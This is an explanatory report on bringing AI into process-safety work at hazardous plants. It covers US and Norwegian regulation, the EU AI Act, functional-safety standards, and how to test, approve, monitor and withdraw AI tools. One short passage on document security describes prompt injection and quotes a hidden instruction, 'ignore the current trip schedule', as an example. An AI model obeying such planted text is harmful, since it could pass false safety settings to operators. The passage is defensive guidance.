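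The study must also cover, among other subjects, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human factors, the location of buildings, and the consequences if safeguards fail. A study that leaves out the earlier incidents is inadequate even if a proper team approved it. For the tower, a record of what the team found before it saw the AI's list would be good evidence of who did the analysis.

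The employer must also consult employees and their representatives on how it conducts and develops hazard studies, and give them access to the results. Introducing an AI that writes the first draft of a study seems to fall under this duty to consult. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and keep the studies and these records for the life of the process.

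The rule's section on operating procedures limits how much a company can delegate to AI in running a plant. Written procedures must give steps for start-up, normal and temporary operation, emergencies and shutdown, and for correcting a departure from the operating limits. They must also assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Automatic shutdowns are still allowed, but a company could not give a control-room AI sole responsibility for deciding to stop the plant. The employer must certify each year that the procedures are current and accurate, so if an assistant answers from an outdated procedure, the company may already have failed to keep its records current.

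An AI that changes setpoints will normally need a management-of-change review, since it alters the plant's technology and procedures. A later version of the model could be exempt only as a like-for-like replacement, which must meet a written specification of what the model has to do. If there is no such specification, the company has no good basis for skipping the review.

### The Risk Management Program and its unfinished revision

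The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme to protect people and the environment outside the plant. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the scheme, explains that EPA based the requirements for one group of plants, called Program 3, on OSHA's rule. J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis* reproduces the EPA text, whose team requirement has the same wording as OSHA's. A hazard study that fails OSHA's team requirement would therefore probably fail EPA's too.

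EPA added requirements to its Risk Management Program rule in 2017, removed or softened some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. On 24 February 2026, it published a proposal to cut back the 2024 version. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), Spencer Fane counts 14 substantive issues and expects the final rule later in the year. The affected provisions include employee participation, third-party audits and the duty to document why a company declined a recommendation, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

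The proposal was not yet law when EPA updated its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page on 3 August, and EPA had not published a final rule by early December 2026. A plant should therefore keep following the existing rule, while allowing for possible changes to obligations due to begin in May 2027.

EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule reduces accidental releases. Norway, by contrast, asks for more caution when knowledge is weak. Norway is judging a new technology and EPA an existing rule, but data on rare accidents are always scarce. The campaign group Earthjustice opposes the cuts, and its *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts over 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths reported at covered facilities since 2004. Those totals show that accidents continue,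 but not how many the disputed provisions would prevent.

OSHA's rule appears to have stayed the same in 2026. OSHA moved its planned revision to its list of long-term actions in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), which covers the July 2026 agenda, mentions no change and explains that a long-term label usually means no progress for at least six months.

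The American and Norwegian duties most relevant to each stage are:

| Stage | US process safety management rule | Norwegian petroleum regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Employees have ready access to procedures, which the employer certifies every year | Decisions rest on adequate information, with their assumptions stated |
| Hazard-study drafting | A qualified team performs the study; the employer resolves its findings | Analyses use recognised, suitable models and state their limitations |
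| Detection of abnormal conditions | The employer inspects and tests controls, including sensors and alarms | A maintenance programme finds and corrects failure modes |
| Predictive alerts | Procedures give the steps for correcting a deviation; operators get refresher training at least every three years | Trained staff can monitor and control the plant at all times |
| Control changes | The employer reviews the change first, and trains the people it affects before start-up | The company qualifies the technology and keeps the shutdown independent |

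These duties accumulate, so a system that adjusts the tower's feed also needs current procedures, a valid hazard study and working sensors. It is less clear whether the American duty to inspect and test controls covers detection software. The rule lists monitoring devices, sensors, alarms and interlocks, and software that operators rely on to find faults seems similar enough to treat the same way.

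### When the EU AI Act applies to a plant

The EU's AI Act (2024) attaches its heaviest duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a plant can qualify as high-risk in two main ways, and both depend on whether it is a safety component. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

In the version adopted in 2024, one way AI can be high-risk is as a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and require an outside body to assess. These include the laws on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI that shuts the tower's feed valve to keep the vessel within its pressure limit could well qualify.

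The other way for AI to count as high-risk is through a list of uses. The list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include chemical plants and oil refineries. The list is narrower than the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, and even in gas supply it covers AI only when the AI is a safety component. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore and energy industries to count as high-risk because energy production falls within that definition, which therefore seems too broad an expectation.

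A retrieval tool or HAZOP drafter would therefore usually fall outside the high-risk class. Detection and predictive alerts are harder to classify. An alert's failure may endanger nobody if the company treats the alert as a convenience and keeps every other safeguard. But if the company removes a level switch because it trusts the alert, the same software is much more likely to count as a safety component.

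For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and the deployer, here the plant. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

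The Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the AI system to a halt in a safe state, but halting the AI does not necessarily make the plant safe. If the tower's AI has just raised the feed, switching the AI off might leave the feed at the higher value. The procedure has to return the tower to a setpoint that people have approved and notify the operator that ordinary control has resumed.

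The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties for the listed uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Many guides still give the original dates, so a company should check the latest consolidated text for its deadline and the current list of product laws. Norway, which is outside the EU, adopts such laws through the European Economic Area agreement.

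### Equinor's objection

Ringstad and colleagues at Equinor argue that the Act's idea of risk doesn't fit major accidents. They think it concerns threats to social and human values, and so best suits the civil and ethical effects of AI. They accept that the high-risk class includes some critical infrastructure, but think it covers only a narrow part of what can go wrong there.

The objection is too strong as a description of the Act's wording. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, a definition familiar to process engineers, and its definition of a safety component refers to danger to people and property.

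The objection applies much more strongly to the way the Act classifies systems. The class depends mainly on a system's intended use and the product law that covers it, and nobody has to calculate how the system's failure would affect the accident frequency. The retrieval tool that returned 95% for the tower's trip setting made an overfill accident 100 times more likely, yet it would probably fall outside the high-risk class because its maker intended it for looking up documents. A company that used the Act's classes to decide how carefully to check its AI tools would therefore check this one too little. Ringstad and colleagues' doubts about treating a person as the ultimate barrier also apply to the Act's emphasis on human oversight.

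### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 demand

Technical standards cover how reliable an automatic shutdown has to be and how a company can show it, which these laws mostly do not specify. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries and is the one plant engineers normally use.

Both standards are voluntary, but other requirements can make them compulsory. OSHA's rule does this indirectly by requiring employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". A company that ignored IEC 61511 would have to show that it had followed another accepted practice. A permit, an insurer or a purchase contract can also require the standard by name.

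The process starts with the risk that remains after the other protection layers. Engineers give each automatic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which for a function that rarely has to act sets how often it may fail when needed:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
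| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The tower's shutdown fails 1 time in 100, which puts it at the upper end of SIL 1. To meet the company's risk limit, it would have to be ten times more reliable, and that would bring it to the upper end of SIL 2.

Engineers then write down exactly what the function must do, such as "close the feed valve when LT-202 reaches 75%". They calculate the chance of random hardware failures, decide whether the function needs spare sensors or valves, and set the interval between tests. Software doesn't wear out, so to control its faults the standards instead require a disciplined process of specification, design, review and testing, with stricter methods at higher levels. People with enough independence assess the work, and any later modification needs an analysis of its effects and fresh verification.

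IEC 61511 also applies the factor-of-ten limit for alarms to any other protective function in the ordinary control system, and adding AI to that system doesn't raise the limit.

### Why learned models fit poorly

A conventional shutdown compares one reading with a set limit, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to a few lines of logic. A learned model's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training on examples. A reviewer could read them all and still not know what the model will do when a transmitter sticks during start-up. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 reflects this difficulty. Its tables of software techniques mark AI fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, so anyone who uses it must justify the choice.

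Testing can't easily make up for the missing specification. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1 time in 100, engineers need 299 successful tests in a row, and for less than 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000. The tests have to be independent and resemble the emergencies in which the plant will need the model. No site has records of 299 overfills, and simulated overfills help only as far as the simulator is accurate. Retraining can change the model's response to any of the tests, so the engineers may have to start the count again.

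Routine proof testing is also harder. A technician can raise the signal from the tower's level sensor to 75% and see whether the feed valve closes. If a model decides from fifty sensors at once, no single test shows that it still works.

These problems are less serious for simple models. A regression with ten fixed coefficients is also learned from data, but engineers can inspect it, work out its limits and stop it from changing after approval. Engineers usually keep more complicated models outside the safety function, with a conventional shutdown that acts regardless of what the AI does.

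### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the gap between these standards and AI in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which describes the problem and possible methods but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can satisfy existing functional safety standards, Class II can do so only with additional methods, and Class III cannot do so with any known methods. The tower's small regression might be in Class I, while a large language model deciding when to trip the feed would probably be in Class III.

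The report also classifies AI systems by their connection to the safety function. On the tower, an AI could be part of the shutdown, or engineers could use it to develop the shutdown's software. An AI that adjusts the feed would be outside the shutdown but would affect how often it has to act. The company could also isolate an AI so that it has no influence on the shutdown. A retrieval tool seems to belong in this last group because it has no connection to the control system, but the wrong trip setting still reached the shutdown when the technician typed it in.

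ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this groundwork into requirements, guidance and examples that a company can follow, each in a separate part. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025. They use technical specifications, which rank below full international standards, when a subject is still developing. A buyer whose supplier claims to comply with TS 22440 should ask which part and which edition or draft the claim refers to, who checked it, and whether the assessment covered the software alone or as connected to the buyer's plant.

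## Testing, approving and withdrawing an AI system

Laws and standards mostly leave the company to decide whether an AI system is good enough for a given job. The company can use one procedure for all five stages, though a tool for background reading might complete it in a few weeks, while one that adjusts the tower's feed might take more than a year. *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order, in which the AI first runs in the background, then advises people, and only later acts within limits.

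| Step | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | A short statement of what the AI may do, for whom and when | Manager of the unit |
| Study how the AI could fail | A hazard study of the AI, with its actions closed | Process safety engineer and an experienced operator |
| Test on past cases | Results on cases the developers never saw, with every miss explained | An engineer who neither built nor chose the tool |
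| Run a silent trial | False, late and missing outputs on live data | Control engineer, or document controller for a retrieval tool |
| Release to a small group | What users did with the output, and which errors they caught | Shift supervisor and a users' representative |
| Approve | All of the above, the completed management-of-change review and a successful switch-off test | Site manager |
| Monitor | Monthly figures against limits set in advance | Manager of the unit |
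| Reapprove or withdraw | A yearly review, or an earlier one after a change or a failure | Site manager |

The supplier provides evidence but doesn't sign the approval. Everyone who signs must be free to refuse, so a manager who has promised savings from the AI shouldn't be the only person approving it. No signature is needed to switch the AI off.

### Writing down the permitted use

For the tower's predictive alert, the statement might read:

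> During steady running on the present feed, the software may warn control-room operators that the tower is filling. Use during start-up needs a separate approval, supported by test results from start-ups. Nobody may remove an alarm, a switch or an inspection because of this software. This approval lasts one year.

The sentence about removing safeguards is there so that the company can still withdraw the system later. If the company removes a level switch because the alert works well, it can no longer turn the alert off safely.

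At this step the company should also ask whether it needs AI, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. A plain mass balance can warn of an overfill, so a company that only wants that warning could skip the learned model and most of the testing below.

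### A hazard study of the AI itself

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to HAZOP, because the ordinary ones, such as "more" and "reverse", do little to reveal how a learned model goes wrong. Chambers is an HSE scientist, but the method is not HSE policy. The worked example is a self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone. Under "drift", it moves more and more erratically as its surroundings change and its parts age.

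The same approach works for an alert. In the fast overfill described earlier, the drain valve shuts and a feed of 100 m³/h fills the tower in 30 minutes. The software would normally send an alert after five minutes, but a network fault delays the readings by another 20 minutes.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Predictive alert for the tower |
| Deviation | Alert arrives late |
| Cause | Readings queue behind a network fault |
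| Consequence | The alert appears after 25 minutes. Cutting the feed takes 10 more, so up to 8 m³ of liquid enters the vapour pipe |
| Safeguards | High-level alarm and automatic shutdown, provided neither uses the delayed data |
| Action | Control engineer to make the screen show "no forecast" when the newest reading is more than two minutes old; trainer to drill crews on the alarm without the alert |

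The forecast would be out of date as well. If the readings were 20 minutes old, the software would show the operator that the tower will be full in 25 minutes, when only five remain. It is safer for the message to give the clock time when the tower will be full and the time of the newest reading.

Slides from the 61508 Association, an industry group for functional safety, suggest further rows for the study (*AI and Functional Safety*, 2024). They treat the handover from a system to a person as a hazard in its own right, because it can be too slow, too fast or too frequent. The handover is too fast, for example, if an AI controller stops controlling in the middle of an upset and the operator has to take over a plant whose conditions are changing, with no time to work out what the AI was doing.

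Failure-mode analysis goes through the AI component by component instead. Chambers scores each failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three. The late alert might score 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, because nobody can see that data are stale:

9 × 4 × 8 = 288

If the screen shows "no forecast" whenever the data are old, the detection score might fall to 2 and the product to 72. The product is useful for comparing fixes, but it can be low even for the most severe failures. In Chambers' worksheet, a deliberate attack on the vehicle's sensors has the highest severity of the four failures, at 10, and the lowest product, at 160. A team should therefore review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

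### What a late alert does to the LOPA

In the earlier example, an alert that arrived in time cut the operator's chance of failing from 10% to 5.5%. Suppose now that the alert is late on 1 occasion in 10, and that operators have come to wait for it, so that they fail every time it is late:

0.9 × 0.055 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.01, or 0.00015 a year, compared with 0.0001 without AI. Under these assumptions, the tower is safer without the alert if more than about 1 alert in 20 is late. The approval should therefore limit late alerts as well as false and missed ones.

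Chambers also applies LOPA to the vehicle, and the result shows how easily an analyst can count too many layers. A navigation error occurs 0.1 times a year. Four layers follow:

- the AI's own anomaly detection, which fails 1 time in 10
- a remote operator who can override the vehicle, 1 in 10
- a separate collision-avoidance system using laser sensors, 1 in 100
- an emergency stop button that an operator has to press, 1 in 10

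Multiplying them gives 0.000001 collisions a year, a tenth of the target. But according to the worksheet, the anomaly detection may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, and two of the layers need a person to notice the problem and act. If the analyst leaves out the anomaly detection and counts the two layers that rely on people as one, the result is 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. Chambers presents the worksheet as conceptual and concludes that independence "cannot be assumed" between layers, which is a good reason not to give all four full credit.

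The study covered only faults caused by the AI, not hardware faults. Also, a factory vehicle can usually stop safely where it is, but a chemical plant often can't stop safely. The study is a starting point for a plant's own study, and Chambers also describes it as an initial step.

### British research that has yet to appear

Little public information is available about a more directly relevant British project, Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ). The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists it among 20 research projects that received grants of up to £200,000. The grant went to Martin Thomson and Richard Waine, of HSE's research centre and the consultancy Emlyn Square, and the project was due to run for about a year.

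HSE now lists research on "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications", supported by the institute, as completed. This is probably the same project under another name. HSE's page doesn't link to a report, and the list of science publications that HSE (2026) updated in July includes none on AI in process safety. A company can't yet use the findings, and a supplier who refers to them should be able to provide the report.

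### What 300 correct answers prove

The next step is a test on past cases. For a retrieval tool, these are questions with known answers. If the tool is wrong with probability p, its chance of getting n questions right in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool that gets 1% of questions wrong has only a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. So if a tool makes no errors in 300 questions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. One error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

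A limit of 1% may still be too high, since it allows 50 wrong answers a year if staff ask 5,000 questions. The figure also applies only to questions like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 test questions concern trips and bypasses, and the tool gets all 30 right, its error rate on such questions could still be almost 10%. If these questions matter most to a plant, the test needs to include more of them.

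Questions that engineers have used to improve the tool are no longer a fair test of it. If they see three wrong answers, change the prompt and run the same 300 questions again, a perfect score shows only that they fixed those three. Someone outside the project should keep a set of new questions for the final test.

*“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Norwegian certification company DNV, points out that AI systems are harder to qualify and maintain if their results vary between runs. Suppose a model gets one trip setting wrong on 1 attempt in 10. A single attempt will usually miss the fault, and ten attempts will reveal it about 65% of the time. Repeating a question measures consistency, but the ten attempts still count as only one test question.

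Even a large test can leave gaps. *Characterisation of AI*, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns that testing may miss edge cases in poorly behaved models. Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* gives an example from drilling. An AI meant to detect and respond to a "kick", a sudden flow of fluid or gas into a well, could miss one whose combination of readings was absent from its training data. For the tower, the equivalent might be a start-up with a stuck transmitter and a half-open bypass.

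### Six months in silence

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live data but the plant's operators can't see its output. Someone else compares the output with what happened. This is a good way to measure false alerts. A model that checks a tower every hour makes 4,380 checks in six months. At a false alert rate of 1%, it would produce about 44 false alerts, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. The trial also shows how the software handles missing data, calibrations and late readings, which test files usually leave out.

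A silent trial can also give cleaner results than normal use, because operators can't make a correct alert look false by acting on it.

It is a poor way to measure how many real faults the AI catches. At two precursors a year, six months will include one on average, with a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of none. Even a full year leaves a 14% chance of none. If one precursor occurs and the model catches it, that proves little, because a model that catches only half of all precursors would have a 50% chance of catching it. Showing with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 90% would require 29 successes in a row, as in the operator drills, and that would take more than 14 years.

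Engineers therefore have to get the missing cases from past events and simulators. They can replay the tower's known overfills and near misses, then simulate others with different feed rates, stuck valves, false level readings and start-ups. The simulated cases must differ in ways that matter, because sixty runs of one fault with different random noise are closer to one case than to sixty.

The report should give the results for past events and simulated events separately, because the simulator includes only the faults its builders thought of. The site manager learns more from "nine of 10 past events and 57 of 60 simulated ones" than from "94%". The report should also give the warning time for each case.

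For control changes, a silent trial is even more limited. The software might record that it would have cut the feed to 85 m³/h, but the plant continues at the 100 m³/h set by the operator, so nobody sees what the cut would have done. Engineers can check whether the proposals looked sensible and stayed within limits, but they can see the effects only in a simulator and, later, in a closely supervised release.

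The trial also needs a rule for when the silent model seems to be right. Letting a tower overfill to protect the experiment would be indefensible. A named engineer reviews the model's output, checks the level independently if the output suggests an overfill, and calls the control room if there is any doubt. After a call, the engineer marks the event in the results because the operators had help. With hourly alerts on a fast process, the plant may need someone on this duty around the clock or accept that nobody will catch the event this way.

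### Releasing it to one crew

The silent trial does not show what people do with the system's output, so the next step is to give that output to one crew or a few engineers. The usual alarms, checks and procedures stay in place. The supervisor records how users responded to each output, how long they took and whether they checked it independently. Trainers add simulated cases of wrong advice because real cases will be too rare.

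According to *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, a summary of HSE's survey of AI uses by the law firm Burges Salmon, companies reported using controlled trials, checks on predictions, human review of high-risk decisions and regular audits. These are sensible measures, but the company still needs to set the pass mark before the trial starts, because almost any result can look good enough after months of work.

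The site manager then reviews the AI's misses as well as its average performance, and either watches a switch-off test, in which the crew runs the unit without the AI, or reads the result. The approval specifies the exact software version, the prompt, the data sources and the limits for false, late and missed outputs.

### Keeping the AI away from the controls

A plant's control network connects its controllers, valves and operator screens. An outside connection gives an attacker a possible way in, so CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no standing access into it. For the tower, a server copies the flow and level readings outward through a one-way link. The AI runs on the other side, and its alerts appear on a separate screen in the control room. An attacker who takes over the AI can send false alerts or block real ones, but cannot reach the feed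 valve through the link.

This arrangement works for retrieval, hazard studies, detection and alerts, but it can't work for an AI that changes setpoints, because those changes have to be sent back into the control network. One option is to run the model inside that network with no outside connection, which makes it harder for the supplier to update. Another is a small gateway that accepts one kind of message, such as a new feed setpoint within 2% of the present one, and rejects everything else. The plant's own engineers should control the gateway's limits. The automatic shutdown system accepts nothing from the model or the gateway. CISA also advises companies to limit AI's active control of plant equipment without a person in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

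Separation doesn't protect the documents. Drawings, logic diagrams and safety information stay useful to attackers for years, and a retrieval tool gathers them in one searchable place. Users should see only the documents they need, and the company should know where the supplier stores its copies. The tool also needs protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the model in a file, such as "ignore the current trip schedule". Only document controllers should be able to add files.

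The agencies' guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns security, but any purchase contract should include several of its requests. The supplier should disclose which functions use AI, let the plant disable them, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A buyer should also ask whether the product works on site without a constant internet connection, because otherwise a broken cable could stop the alert from reaching operators during an upset.

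### Which changes need a new review

An approval covers the version that people tested. The table gives a reasonable minimum for later changes.

| Change | Management of change? | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Yes | All past cases, then the old and new versions side by side in a silent trial |
| Engineers retrain the model | Yes | The same cases for both versions, with a reason for each new miss |
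| Someone edits the prompt | Yes, though a short review may do for background reading | The fixed question set, asking trip and bypass questions several times |
| Document controllers add files | No for an approved routine revision; yes for a new unit or type of document | Ask for the changed values and check that the old ones no longer appear |
| A technician replaces a sensor | Yes, unless engineers have shown that the model is unaffected | Compare the new readings with the old, then replay past faults |

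The last row is easy to miss because replacing a flow meter like for like may not require an equipment review. However, the model may have learned the old meter's noise or its tendency to read 1% high. When the noise or offset disappears, the model can start raising false alerts or stop recognising a fault.

Comparing average scores isn't enough after an update. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 45 of 50 past faults, but the new one misses three that the old one caught. If one of those three is the tower overfill, the update has made the plant less safe even though the score is the same.

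Suppliers that host a language model on their own computers can change it without anyone at the plant doing anything. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change, and the tool should stop if it detects a version that the plant hasn't approved. When a supplier retires the old version, the plant has to approve the new one in time or work without it.

Changes to the plant matter just as much. Switching the tower to a lighter liquid could cause a detector to give wrong results even if its software hasn't changed. Every management-of-change form can include the question "Which AI systems use this equipment, document or procedure?" To answer it, the plant needs an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them. CISA also recommends such an inventory.

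CISA encourages companies to keep refining models with new plant data. This can reduce false alerts, but at least part of the testing has to be repeated after each refinement. A few planned updates a year are easier to control than a model that learns continuously.

### Noticing a slow decline

Accuracy can also fall without any deliberate change, as equipment ages and operators run the unit differently. There may be only two real faults a year, so the decline is hard to detect by counting how many the system catches. The plant therefore needs indicators that produce results every week.

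Forecasts are the best source of evidence about whether an AI system is still working properly. If the software predicts a tower's level an hour ahead, it can compare its predictions with an independently verified reading 24 times a day, even when nothing is wrong. A steadily growing error means that the model or an instrument has changed. For retrieval tools, someone can rerun a fixed set of questions each month. For detectors, engineers can replay the same past faults and see whether the warnings come later than they used to.

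False alerts are another indicator. At 88 a year, the average is about seven a month. If they occur independently, the chance of 15 or more in a month is less than 1 in 100, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. A month with none is even more suspicious, with a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. A stopped data feed is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the system.

Chambers warns that reassessing risk on fixed dates, or only after set triggers, can miss some of the ways AI risk changes over time. Continuous monitoring helps, but it has to be independent of the AI. Markussen and colleagues point out that an AI may raise no alarm when it faces a situation outside its training. They think the people who have to notice this need time and a deep understanding of the process, and that understanding the process usually matters more than knowing how the AI works.

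### Turning it off

CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems. For the tower's alert, any of these could be enough to suspend it at once:

- It misses a real precursor, or sends a correct alert too late for the operator to act.
- The software version, prompt or data source differs from the approved one.
- Its data are stale, or the sight glass that operators use to check it is out of service.
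- The supplier reports a fault that could affect its advice.
- The operator on duty no longer trusts it.

The last item needs no proof beforehand, and an engineer can investigate afterwards.

Suspending the alert also removes some protection. A model that catches 1.8 precursors a year has about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one in any three months, so the plant should replace it with another check, such as an hourly level reading at the sight glass. The supervisor tells every shift, takes references to the alert out of the procedures and removes it from the screen, because a panel that still shows "no alerts" could lead operators to think the model is running.

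Withdrawal can also be partial. An AI that changes setpoints can go back to recommending them, and an unreliable alert can return to a silent trial while engineers look for the cause. Before either returns to its previous role, staff repeat the steps that the fault called into question, and the site manager signs again.

All of this depends on staff remembering how to run the unit without the AI. CISA suggests training them to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. Besides practising upsets on the simulator, crews can regularly work shifts without the AI when the unit is running steadily. If a crew can no longer manage without the AI, the company has come to depend on it without ever approving that, and should restore the crew's skills before extending the AI's use.

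### Recording what went wrong

When a plant withdraws an AI system after a failure, other plants need to know what it learned, but there is hardly any system for telling them. In 2025, Havtil had no AI incident reports and no criteria for them, and it had seen no systematic reporting within companies. At an international regulators' conference that autumn, Havtil's Bergh still described the criteria as unclear and knew of no AI incident that had been investigated in the petroleum industry. With so little reporting in place, the absence of reports does not show that AI has been safe in that industry.

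Britain had a similar gap in November 2026, when the parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the things missing from AI regulation. The MPs were concerned with the most capable general-purpose models, not chemical plants. The UK AI Security Institute gave a grant to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them.

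A company can define an AI incident itself without waiting for a regulator. It can record one whenever an output that someone could have acted on is wrong, late or missing, whenever someone rejects a correct output, and whenever the software changes without approval. The technician who receives the old 95% trip setting but finds the right value in the trip schedule would then file a report, even though nothing happened to the tower.

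Each report needs the input, the output, the software version, the time the output appeared and what the person did next. CISA adds that the AI should have its own identity in the plant's logs. If it shares an operator's login, an investigator looking at a feed increase at 03:10 can't tell whether a person or the software made it.
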